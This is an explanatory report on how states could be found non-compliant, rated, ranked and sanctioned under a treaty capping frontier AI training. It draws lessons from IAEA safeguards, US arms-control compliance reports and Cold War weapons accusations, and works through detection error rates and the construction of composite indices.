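# Rating and sanctioning states under an AI treaty: compliance findings, rankings and penalties, and their record in nuclear, chemical and climate agreements

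## What compliance rating is, and which AI agreements it could serve

Compliance rating is the grading of states by how fully they keep their obligations under an international agreement. A treaty body, a group of governments or a private research group compares what a state promised with what it did, and gives the result as a grade or score. Nuclear, chemical and climate agreements each have their own procedures for handling compliance. Several groups have drafted treaties that would cap or halt the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and any such treaty would need a way to tell which states keep it. No binding treaty of that kind existed in December 2026.

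### The work of a compliance system

An AI treaty could require each state party (a state that has formally accepted the treaty and owes the other parties compliance) to prevent AI training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A limit on training stated in FLOP is called a compute threshold.

The drafters must first define the obligation precisely enough for someone to test it. They must settle, for example, whether later fine-tuning of a finished model counts toward the total, and whether a government breaks the rule when a firm on its soil trains a model without its knowledge. Inspectors and analysts then gather evidence, perhaps from chip inventories, electricity use or visits to data centres. This step is called verification, though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for, inspects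 and monitors nuclear material, calls it safeguards. An authorised body then judges whether the evidence shows a breach and decides how much of its judgement to publish. The other parties respond with help, criticism or penalties. If the state returns to compliance, they restore what they took away, which is called reinstatement. Some agreements also prepare for a relapse with a snapback, a rule that brings lifted sanctions back unless a new vote stops them, so that a veto cannot block their return.

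A treaty can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. For example, inspectors may have good evidence, but the governments judging compliance may decline to vote on it. It therefore helps to distinguish the possible outcomes, which news reports often conflate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding of non-compliance | A formal judgement by an authorised body that a state has broken an obligation | In June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement |
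| Compliance rating | A grade or score for one state | Climate Action Tracker, a private research project, grades national climate action on five steps, the lowest being "critically insufficient" |
| Ranking | An ordering of states by their ratings | The Climate Change Performance Index orders some sixty countries and leaves the first three places empty, because its compilers think no country has earned them |
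| Censure | A formal resolution that criticises a named state, without material penalty | In June 2022 the IAEA Board criticised Iran for insufficient cooperation over undeclared sites |
| Suspension of rights | Temporary loss of votes, offices or benefits under the treaty | In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote |
| Referral | Passing a case from a treaty body to the UN Security Council | In February 2006 the IAEA Board reported Iran's case to the Council |
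| Sanctions | Economic, trade, financial or travel restrictions | In October 2006 the Security Council banned sales of heavy weapons and luxury goods to North Korea |

A finding is a legal decision on whether a state has complied, and only a body with authority under the treaty can make one. Anyone can publish a rating. A ranking compares states with one another, so a state's position may not show whether it complies. Some state comes last even when all of them comply, and unless the compilers leave the top places empty, some state comes first even when none do. Naming, which means publishing a state's identity along with its failure, can accompany a finding, rating or ranking, but a treaty body can also keep a finding confidential.

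### Three accounts of why states comply

Whether a public ranking would help depends on why states comply with treaties, which scholars have debated since the early 1990s.

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out what is now called the management account in *On Compliance* (1993) and their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They presume that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate the terms and consent to them, so the terms already reflect their interests. Recalculating the national interest at every decision takes effort, so ministries mostly follow the existing rule. Officials also accept the norm that promises bind. Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to vague treaty language, to a lack of money, staff or administrative reach, or to the years that pass between a promise and the social or economic change it requires. Because punishment fixes none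 of these problems, they recommend regular reporting, technical and financial help, settlement of disputes about what the text means, and persistent argument with states that fall short. They accept that some states cheat on purpose, but think that such cases are rare and that sanctions cost too much and need too much political effort to be the ordinary tool.

On this account, a low ranking shows where a state needs help. It should lead to improvement if the state then gets that help, but will do little if the state is unable to do better. Public embarrassment might even make matters worse, because a state that expects it has a reason to report less.

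George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the standard statement of the enforcement account. They grant that most states keep most treaties but deny that this supports the management account, because states choose which treaties to write and join, and mostly choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. A deeper treaty offers each member a larger gain from cheating while the others comply, so it needs a larger penalty to deter cheating.

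The argument can be reduced to one inequality, which simplifies the repeated games in their paper. Let g be what a state gains by breaking the treaty, p the chance that the others detect the breach and respond, and L the loss they then impose. The state complies when g ≤ p × L. If a state gains 10 units from a breach and the others catch and punish half of all breaches, the loss must be at least 20 units. If L is zero, only treaties that no state gains by breaking will survive.

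A ranking of compliance with a shallow treaty would contain almost no information, because states would get excellent marks. In a deep treaty, a ranking would have little effect by itself, though it could raise p by making a breach harder for other governments to overlook. It would matter most where a bad mark triggered a penalty.

The third account treats a good reputation as an asset. Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, argued in *How International Law Works* (2008) that self-interested states keep treaties because of reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. By reputation he means other states' estimate, based on past conduct, of how likely a government is to honour its legal commitments. A government with a poor reputation has to offer more to get the same deal next time. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, studied states that had formally promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict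 payments for current transactions, such as trade. She found in 2000 that a government was more likely to keep this promise when others in its region kept theirs. She interpreted this as concern for reputation among investors, who could move their money to a neighbouring country. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the states which made the promise already differed from those which did not, so the treaty may have attracted likely compliers more than it changed states' behaviour. This is the same selection problem that Downs and his co-authors raised, and it affects nearly all evidence on treaties. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons turned to a different audience, the citizens, litigants and courts who use a treaty against their own government.

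The reputation account gives the most reason to expect a ranking to have some effect without aid or penalties attached. A ranking should work where it reveals a fact its audience did not know, and where that audience can withhold something the state wants. Guzman himself expected reputation to matter least where the stakes are highest, and he counted arms agreements among those cases.

A cap on frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) would forbid something that companies and governments now spend heavily to do, so it would be a very deep treaty by the measure of Downs and his co-authors. The good compliance record of ordinary treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with this one. The enforcement account deserves the most weight for the states with the most to gain from cheating. The management account fits better for a small state that cannot find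 all the chips on its own territory.

### International AI agreements in December 2026

The AI agreements that governments have announced so far would give a rating body little to rate. The closest to a binding agreement is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how capable a system may become. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site that draws on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, lists the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan among the signatories. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least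 three of them by Council of Europe member states, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one. The convention's text also requires a three-month wait after the fifth ratification, so it could not have entered into force before January 2027.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has only signed a treaty must still refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how members carry it out, but as Portfolio notes, the conference is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now valuable mainly as a signal. Governments gained a reputational benefit when they signed, before anyone could check their performance. This fits poorly with the reputation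 account, in which the benefit must depend on what states do after signing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence binds no state. President Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require the companies to publish their audit results, PYMNTS reported. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, examines the accord's one page of text. The companies state a belief that each of them "should" put in place four layers of controls and audits. Even a well-informed judge could not find that a company had broken a statement of what it believes it should do. The word "will" appears only near the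 end, where the companies promise to meet regularly on standards and best practices. CFIUS agreements have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the former official objects that the accord leaves others to create those conditions.

The third arrangement is between China and the United States, the two states whose participation a limit on frontier AI would need most. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House on a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported from the White House, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the next meeting of what Washington calls the "Super Intelligence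 Dialogue" was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, no public statement had specified who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

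Whether the November exchange took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, but the dialogue is a separate meeting of officials. The two governments had set that meeting for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. The White House gave the deadline as November, while 聯合新聞網 reported that the agreed term was the fourth quarter of the year. A meeting in mid-December would meet only the second deadline, and this ambiguity exists because nobody has written the obligation down in agreed words.

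The Shenzhen talks also produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but none of the written statements released after the talks includes this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The two governments have not settled which operations count as major or explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). These understandings are political and have no legal force, and neither side has announced a penalty for ignoring them. A treaty does not look close either. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported.

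### The draft treaties

Researchers and campaign groups have proposed binding limits, but no government has adopted one. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. It proposes halting progress toward artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to figures the paper cites.

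*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same aim and main threshold but different institutions. It would found an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a technical secretariat and a fifteen-member executive council that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council. It would also require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. At the chip speed given in the draft, sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The drafters say they are not versed in international law.

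*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Companies could continue development above a compute threshold, subject to audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier drafts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global compute cap in 2023, with a yearly meeting in Geneva to revise it. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it altogether above 2.5 × 10^25. Robert Trager and co-authors proposed that an international body certify whole jurisdictions, which comes closest to rating states. The campaign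 group PauseAI has also published a proposal.

The proposals' lowest thresholds range from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (PauseAI), a factor of ten thousand. If a state hosted a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the run would be far above Miotti and Wasil's threshold and well below PauseAI's compute threshold. The state would comply with Scher and colleagues' proposal if it had obtained approval for the run.

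## Reaching a finding: the evidence, the judge and the wording

Once a treaty has set a threshold, someone has to decide whether a particular state has crossed it. The IAEA has been making such decisions for more than fifty years, mostly under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. In that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. The agency's permanent staff, the Secretariat, gather and assess the evidence. Its Board of Governors, made up of thirty-five governments, decides whether the evidence shows a breach.

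### Declaration and inspection

A state first concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material on its territory. It gives the agency an opening inventory and the design of each facility, and then reports regularly on what has come in and gone out. Inspectors test these reports by calculating how much material is missing from the books:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

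Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left, so if inspectors measure 104.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off, since nobody can weigh the residue in pipes and filters exactly. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.6 kg, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time even when nothing had been taken. In planning its sampling, the agency usually accepts a false alarm rate of 5% or less, which in this plant would set the alarm threshold at a gap of about 1 kg.

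Inspectors also take samples, check seals for tampering and review footage from cameras that run between visits. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, acquired more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

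All this accounting starts from what the state has declared. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme alongside the facilities they had been visiting. Checking the declared uranium more carefully would not have exposed it. The agency responded in 1997 with the additional protocol, an optional second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres would miss unregistered ones, just as the agency missed Iraq's secret programme.

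### The annual conclusion

Each year the IAEA Secretariat draws a conclusion about each state under safeguards. Staff must first deal with the anomalies and inconsistencies that came up during the year, according to the agency's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*. The best result is the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, staff must complete their evaluations and find no sign that the state diverted declared material from peaceful use, produced or processed nuclear material at declared sites without declaring it, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere else. If they have found no sign of diversion but are still examining whether the state has anything undeclared, they conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities.

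The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, with these results:

| Agreements in force | Conclusion for 2024 | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluations complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluations continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
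| Comprehensive agreement without additional protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | None | 15 |
| Agreement on particular items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary agreement (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States) | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |

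The agency does not call these grades, but governments treat the top one as a distinction. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reported that the United Arab Emirates had secured the agency's highest assurance for a fourth year. The broader conclusion also makes a state eligible for "integrated safeguards", which Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) defines as an optimised combination of the available measures, and which usually means fewer routine inspections. Of the 75 states with the broader conclusion for 2024, 71 had integrated safeguards, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

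A state's place in the table depends heavily on which agreements it has accepted. The IAEA considers its access sufficient to give credible assurance about undeclared material only where both the comprehensive agreement and the additional protocol are in force, so a state without the protocol cannot reach the top of the table however well it behaves.

The fifteen states without a conclusion in 2024 show how a change in the agency's standard can be mistaken for a change in states' compliance. They have little or no nuclear material, and each had signed a small quantities protocol in its original 1974 form. That form suspends their duty to send an opening inventory and limits the agency's right to inspect, so the IAEA regards its ability to draw a sound conclusion about them as badly impaired. The Board recognised this weakness in 2005, but the 2023 figures, which JAEA prints beside those for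 2024, still put no state in this category. In 2024 the agency stopped drawing conclusions it could not support, so a time series would show fifteen states deteriorating that year.

An individual state can also lose the broader conclusion. In the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the Director General told the Board that the Secretariat could no longer draw it for one state, which his summary did not name. The agency marked that report for official use only, and the public gets a shorter statement.

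The five nuclear-weapon states receive a favourable conclusion that covers very little. They choose which facilities to offer for safeguards, and in 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten facilities across all five countries, by JAEA's count. In its statement published that year, the IAEA (2024) found "no indication" that any of them had withdrawn material from safeguards without declaring it. The value of that finding depends on what the inspectors examined, which did not include the weapons programmes.

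### The Director General and the Board

A poor annual conclusion is not itself a finding of non-compliance, which the Board makes under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a breach has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it at once, and must report it to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance, and the agency may suspend the state's privileges as a member.

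The Board often requests the report that it later votes on. It asked for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of Iran's undeclared material by spring 2025, and the Director General, Rafael Grossi, responded with the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He told the governors that without Iran's help the IAEA could not "provide assurance" that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful, but he left the legal judgement to them. Nineteen governments voted to find Iran in breach, three voted against and eleven abstained. A finding needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, excluding abstentions.

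Under paragraph 19 of the standard comprehensive agreement, the Board may report a state if the agency is "not able to verify" that no material was diverted to a weapon. The Board does not have to prove that diversion took place. This places much of the burden of proof on the state, which holds most of the evidence. Without such a rule, a government could prevent a finding by denying inspectors access.

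The Board has found six states non-compliant: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2005 and 2025) and Syria (2011).

The list omits South Korea, which told the agency in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000, part of it to 77%, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s, all without declaring it. The Board's chairman expressed serious concern, but the governors made no finding. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had headed the agency's safeguards department until 2005, later argued that such inconsistency weakened the system, because "non-compliance" had no agreed definition and the governors could apply it to some states and spare others. The governors had reasons to be lenient, since the quantities were tiny and South Korea had come forward and cooperated. The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) describes a non-compliance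 report to the Security Council as an alert to a possible undeclared weapons programme, and few governors suspected South Korea of having one. Even so, Goldschmidt's argument is stronger, because the Board could have found a breach and then recorded that South Korea had remedied it, whereas making no finding gave every state accused later a precedent to cite.

### A government as judge

The United States publishes its own judgements on other countries' compliance without needing approval from any treaty body. Section 403 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, requires the president to send Congress, by 15 April each year, a report prepared by the Secretary of State. The Director of National Intelligence must concur in the report, while the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff need only be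 consulted. So in principle, the director can refuse to endorse a charge that the evidence does not support. If the president misses the deadline, the director must send Congress a separate assessment of other countries by 15 June.

The statute also keeps the department from quietly dropping a case by requiring each report to discuss every significant question raised since 1995 that remains unresolved. If two reports in a row find that a country is not fully meeting its binding non-proliferation commitments to the United States, the second must assess what actions would compensate for the violation.

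The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, uses a fixed scale of terms. A "violation" means the United States has determined that a state broke a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means it has reason to believe the state may have done so, but is too unsure of the facts or the law to make a determination. For political commitments, which are not legally binding, the department uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". It makes no findings about what a state might do in the future.

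The entry on Burma is typical of the milder findings. The department writes that the evidence does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the NPT in 2024, but that it remains concerned about a lack of openness over past nuclear work. It had given the details in 2011 and 2012 and had no new analysis to add. Simply counting the countries in the report would put Burma in the same group as North Korea, which the department finds in violation.

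The department states that the United States complied with all of its arms control obligations in 2024, and that whenever another government raised a "legitimate" concern, officials reviewed the matter and confirmed that the country had complied. It classes the US decision to withhold data and inspections from Russia under the New START treaty as a lawful response to Russian violations. These statements may all be correct, but the same department negotiates the treaties, defends American conduct and writes the verdict, so a favourable verdict is weak evidence of compliance.

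Critics on opposite sides have criticised the report. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity". They complained that it contained few firm conclusions and was about a third as long as the 2005 edition. On biological weapons, for example, the department found it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations, and by their account it had not raised the matter with Moscow. They suspected that the United States lacked the satellites, sensors and intelligence staff to reach firmer judgements, but they also blamed a culture that tolerated violations. They urged Congress to demand a more thorough analysis and a clearer account of how the United States should respond to other countries' violations.

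*The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2020, made the opposite complaint. That year the department assessed that Russia had carried out nuclear experiments with an explosive yield, but added that it did not know "how many, if any", self-sustaining ones had taken place in 2019. It said only that it could not rule out Chinese activity inconsistent with China's promise not to test. It kept the supporting details in a classified annex. The federation argued that the administration was using such charges to justify leaving treaties. It also pointed out that the department accused Russia of breaking informal pledges from 1991 and 1992 on short-range nuclear weapons, but did not mention that a planned American sea-launched missile would break the United States' own pledge.

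The department's definitions partly answer Heritage, since an honest "concern" is better than a "violation" that the evidence does not support. They do little to answer the federation, because a reader without a security clearance cannot tell whether a concern rests on strong secret evidence or on almost nothing.

Outsiders have since been able to see some of the evidence in the dispute over Chinese testing. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, said that China had conducted an explosive nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled the shock by setting it off in a large cavern. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) also reports the response of Rob Floyd, head of the organisation that monitors the world for such tests. Floyd said that its network had detected no event on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and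 that later analysis had not changed this. But the network can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and DiNanno had spoken of preparations for tests in the hundreds of tons.

Later that month his colleague Christopher Yeaw released some declassified details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's test site, and Yeaw said the signals were typical of a single explosion and unlike mining. He called it a "probable explosion", a weaker claim than DiNanno's. China's ambassador rejected the charge as a pretext for new American tests. The charge remains unproven. An on-site inspection might have settled it, but the test-ban treaty that would allow one is not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has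 ratified it.

### Yellow rain and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Two Cold War accusations against the Soviet Union went wrong in different ways. On 13 September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people bled, vomited and died. Similar accounts had come from Cambodia and Afghanistan. An American laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The United States blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. Such attacks would have broken the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping biological and toxin weapons.

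Other scientists examined the yellow spots and found pollen, much of it with the protein digested. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and several colleagues concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. In 1984 they watched swarms in Thailand produce a yellow shower in flight. Laboratories in several countries tested further samples and mostly found no toxin, and an American government team that worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1985 could not corroborate the refugees' accounts.

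The United States never withdrew the charge, and it still has defenders. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued in 2007, from declassified records, that the refugees' testimony fitted some kind of chemical or toxin attack. Bee droppings are a better explanation for the spots than for the illnesses. But the public case had rested on the toxin, and Haig had announced it largely on the basis of one sample, before other laboratories could try to repeat the result.

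During the same years the Soviet Union was committing one of the largest known breaches of any arms control treaty. It ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. Shortly before, it had founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that was developing anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons when the treaty was ratified. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

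Washington formally accused Moscow of violating the convention in 1984 but could not prove it. The convention had no inspectors. A state could take a complaint to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union held a veto there. In 1988 Meselson called the story about the meat plausible, misled by the scepticism that had served him well over yellow rain. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later Meselson and his colleagues published a study that placed most of the victims in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

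The finding in American reports on Russia's biological work changed from "unclear" in 2012 to a violation by the 2021 edition, which assessed that Russia maintained an offensive programme.

A standard of proof strict enough to stop the yellow rain charge would also have delayed a finding against the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk until 1992. A convention with inspectors might have done better in both cases, because they could have collected their own samples in Laos and asked to enter the laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Where the accused state can refuse such access, the treaty's drafters have to choose between risking more false findings and risking more missed or late ones.

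### How often an accused state is innocent

Suppose, using invented figures, that a treaty has 20 parties and 2 of them cheat. A first check, perhaps an analysis of electricity use and chip purchases, flags 80% of cheats and 10% of compliant states. On average it flags 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 cheats and 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 compliant states. The probability that a flagged state is guilty is therefore 1.6 ÷ 3.4, or 47%, so an official who accused every flagged state would be wrong about more than half of them.

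The check is fairly good, but with nine compliant states for every cheat, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If half the parties cheated, the same check would flag 8 cheats for every compliant state, so 89% of flagged states would be guilty. A flag therefore becomes less reliable as compliance improves.

The treaty body could add a second check, such as an on-site inspection, with the same error rates as the first and mistakes that are independent of it. It could then accuse a state only when both checks flag it, or whenever at least one does.

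| Rule for accusing a state | Cheats accused, of 2 | Compliant states accused, of 18 | Chance that an accused state is guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check alone | 1.6 (80%) | 1.8 | 47% |
| Both checks flag it | 1.28 (64%) | 0.18 | 88% |
| Either check flags it | 1.92 (96%) | 3.42 | 36% |

Requiring both checks cuts false accusations to a tenth. The chance that the body accuses at least one innocent state in a given round falls from 85% to 17%. But 36% of cheats now escape, up from 20%, which weakens deterrence. By the inequality g ≤ p × L, a state that would gain 10 units from cheating stays honest if it faces a loss of at least 12.5 units when the chance of detection and response is 80%, or about 15.6 units when the chance is 64%.

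The improvement also depends on the checks being independent. Two intelligence services that read the same satellite image will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. Haig could have checked his laboratory result by having a second laboratory test fresh samples, but not by conducting more interviews in the refugee camps.

The calculation gives a treaty body reason not to publish the result of a first check under a state's name. A falsely accused state has less reason to admit inspectors next time, and governments that have seen several accusations fail will take a true one less seriously. The body can still act on a first flag in private by questioning the state and sending inspectors. It needs a deadline, because a prohibited training run may take only months and a cheating state could finish one while a confidential inquiry continues.

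Some states will refuse the second check. The body can then publish the refusal, which it has observed and does not have to infer. The IAEA has done roughly this with Iran. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four governments noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. That statement is true whether or not Iran has diverted any of the material.

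## Turning findings into a score or a ranking

A finding of non-compliance usually concerns one state and one obligation. An AI treaty would contain several obligations, such as limits on training, access for inspectors and regular reporting, so comparing the parties overall would require combining the findings on each. The usual tool is a composite index, a single number calculated from many measurements. The choices its compilers make can determine which state ranks first.

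### Building an index

The compilers begin by choosing indicators, the things they will measure. One might be whether a state's law requires firms to register large clusters of AI chips, and another how many days late the state filed its annual report. A yes-or-no answer and a number of days cannot be added together, so the compilers convert each to a common scale, usually 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value)

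On a scale of 0 to 100, if the best value for lateness is 0 days and the worst is 180, a state that files 45 days late scores 75. Some compilers take the worst value from the slowest state in the group. If that state filed 450 days late, the first state would score 90 for the same delay. Fixed end points prevent one state's lateness from raising another's score.

Next come the weights, which set how much each indicator counts. With scores x₁, x₂, x₃ and weights w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to 1, the weighted sum is:

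S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Index compilers who are unsure how to weight the components often weight them equally. Fulton, Tomic and Sharma (2026) argue in *From Equal Weights to Empirical Weights* that equal weighting is itself an assumption and should not be treated as a neutral default. The AHS Index (2026), which covers health security, starts with neutral weights but lets users change them.

An index can also end up with weights that nobody chose. The World Economic Forum's *Energy Transition Index 2026* (2026) averages its 44 indicators in layers, first into sub-dimensions, then into dimensions and finally into two sub-indices. In any index of this kind, an indicator counts for more if it is grouped with fewer others. Suppose two dimensions each make up half the total, and one contains two indicators while the other contains eight. Each indicator in the first dimension then carries 25%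 of the result, and each in the second carries 6.25%.

The last step is to test how far the result depends on these choices. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission, advises compilers to vary the indicators, scales and weights and see which positions stay the same. Errors in the data need a similar check. Transparency International Ukraine's *Short Methodology Note* explains that the Corruption Perceptions Index for 2025 averages at least three sources for each country and includes a standard error based on how much those sources disagree. If two states score 72 and 70, each with an independent standard error of 3, there is only about a 68% chance that the first is really ahead, which a table ranking them fifth and sixth would not show.

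### Three states and four methods

Three hypothetical parties to an AI treaty each receive separate scores for keeping to the limits on training, giving inspectors access and reporting. State A scores 40, 90 and 95; State B scores 80, 70 and 65; and State C scores 75, 75 and 60. The table compares four ways of combining these scores.

| Method | State A | State B | State C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
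| Weighted sum, equal weights | 75.0 | 71.7 | 70.0 | A, B, C |
| Weighted sum, limits counted twice | 66.3 | 73.8 | 71.3 | B, C, A |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 69.9 | 71.4 | 69.6 | B, A, C |
| Lowest score counts | 40 | 65 | 60 | B, C, A |

State A has by far the worst record on limits but still comes first under equal weights, which give limits 33% of the total. A small increase in that weight changes the ranking. If access and reporting split the remaining weight evenly, A falls behind B once limits count for more than about 38%, and behind C at about 42%. B and C stay in the same order at every weight on limits above zero, so a compiler could publish that comparison with more confidence.

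The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights and three scores, it is the cube root of their product:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3)

The geometric mean penalises uneven records, and a zero on any indicator makes the overall score zero. The UN Development Programme adopted it for the Human Development Index in 2010 so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling. High scores can still partly offset a low one, however. If State A raised its access and reporting scores to 100 and left its limits score unchanged, its geometric mean would rise to 73.7, above State B's.

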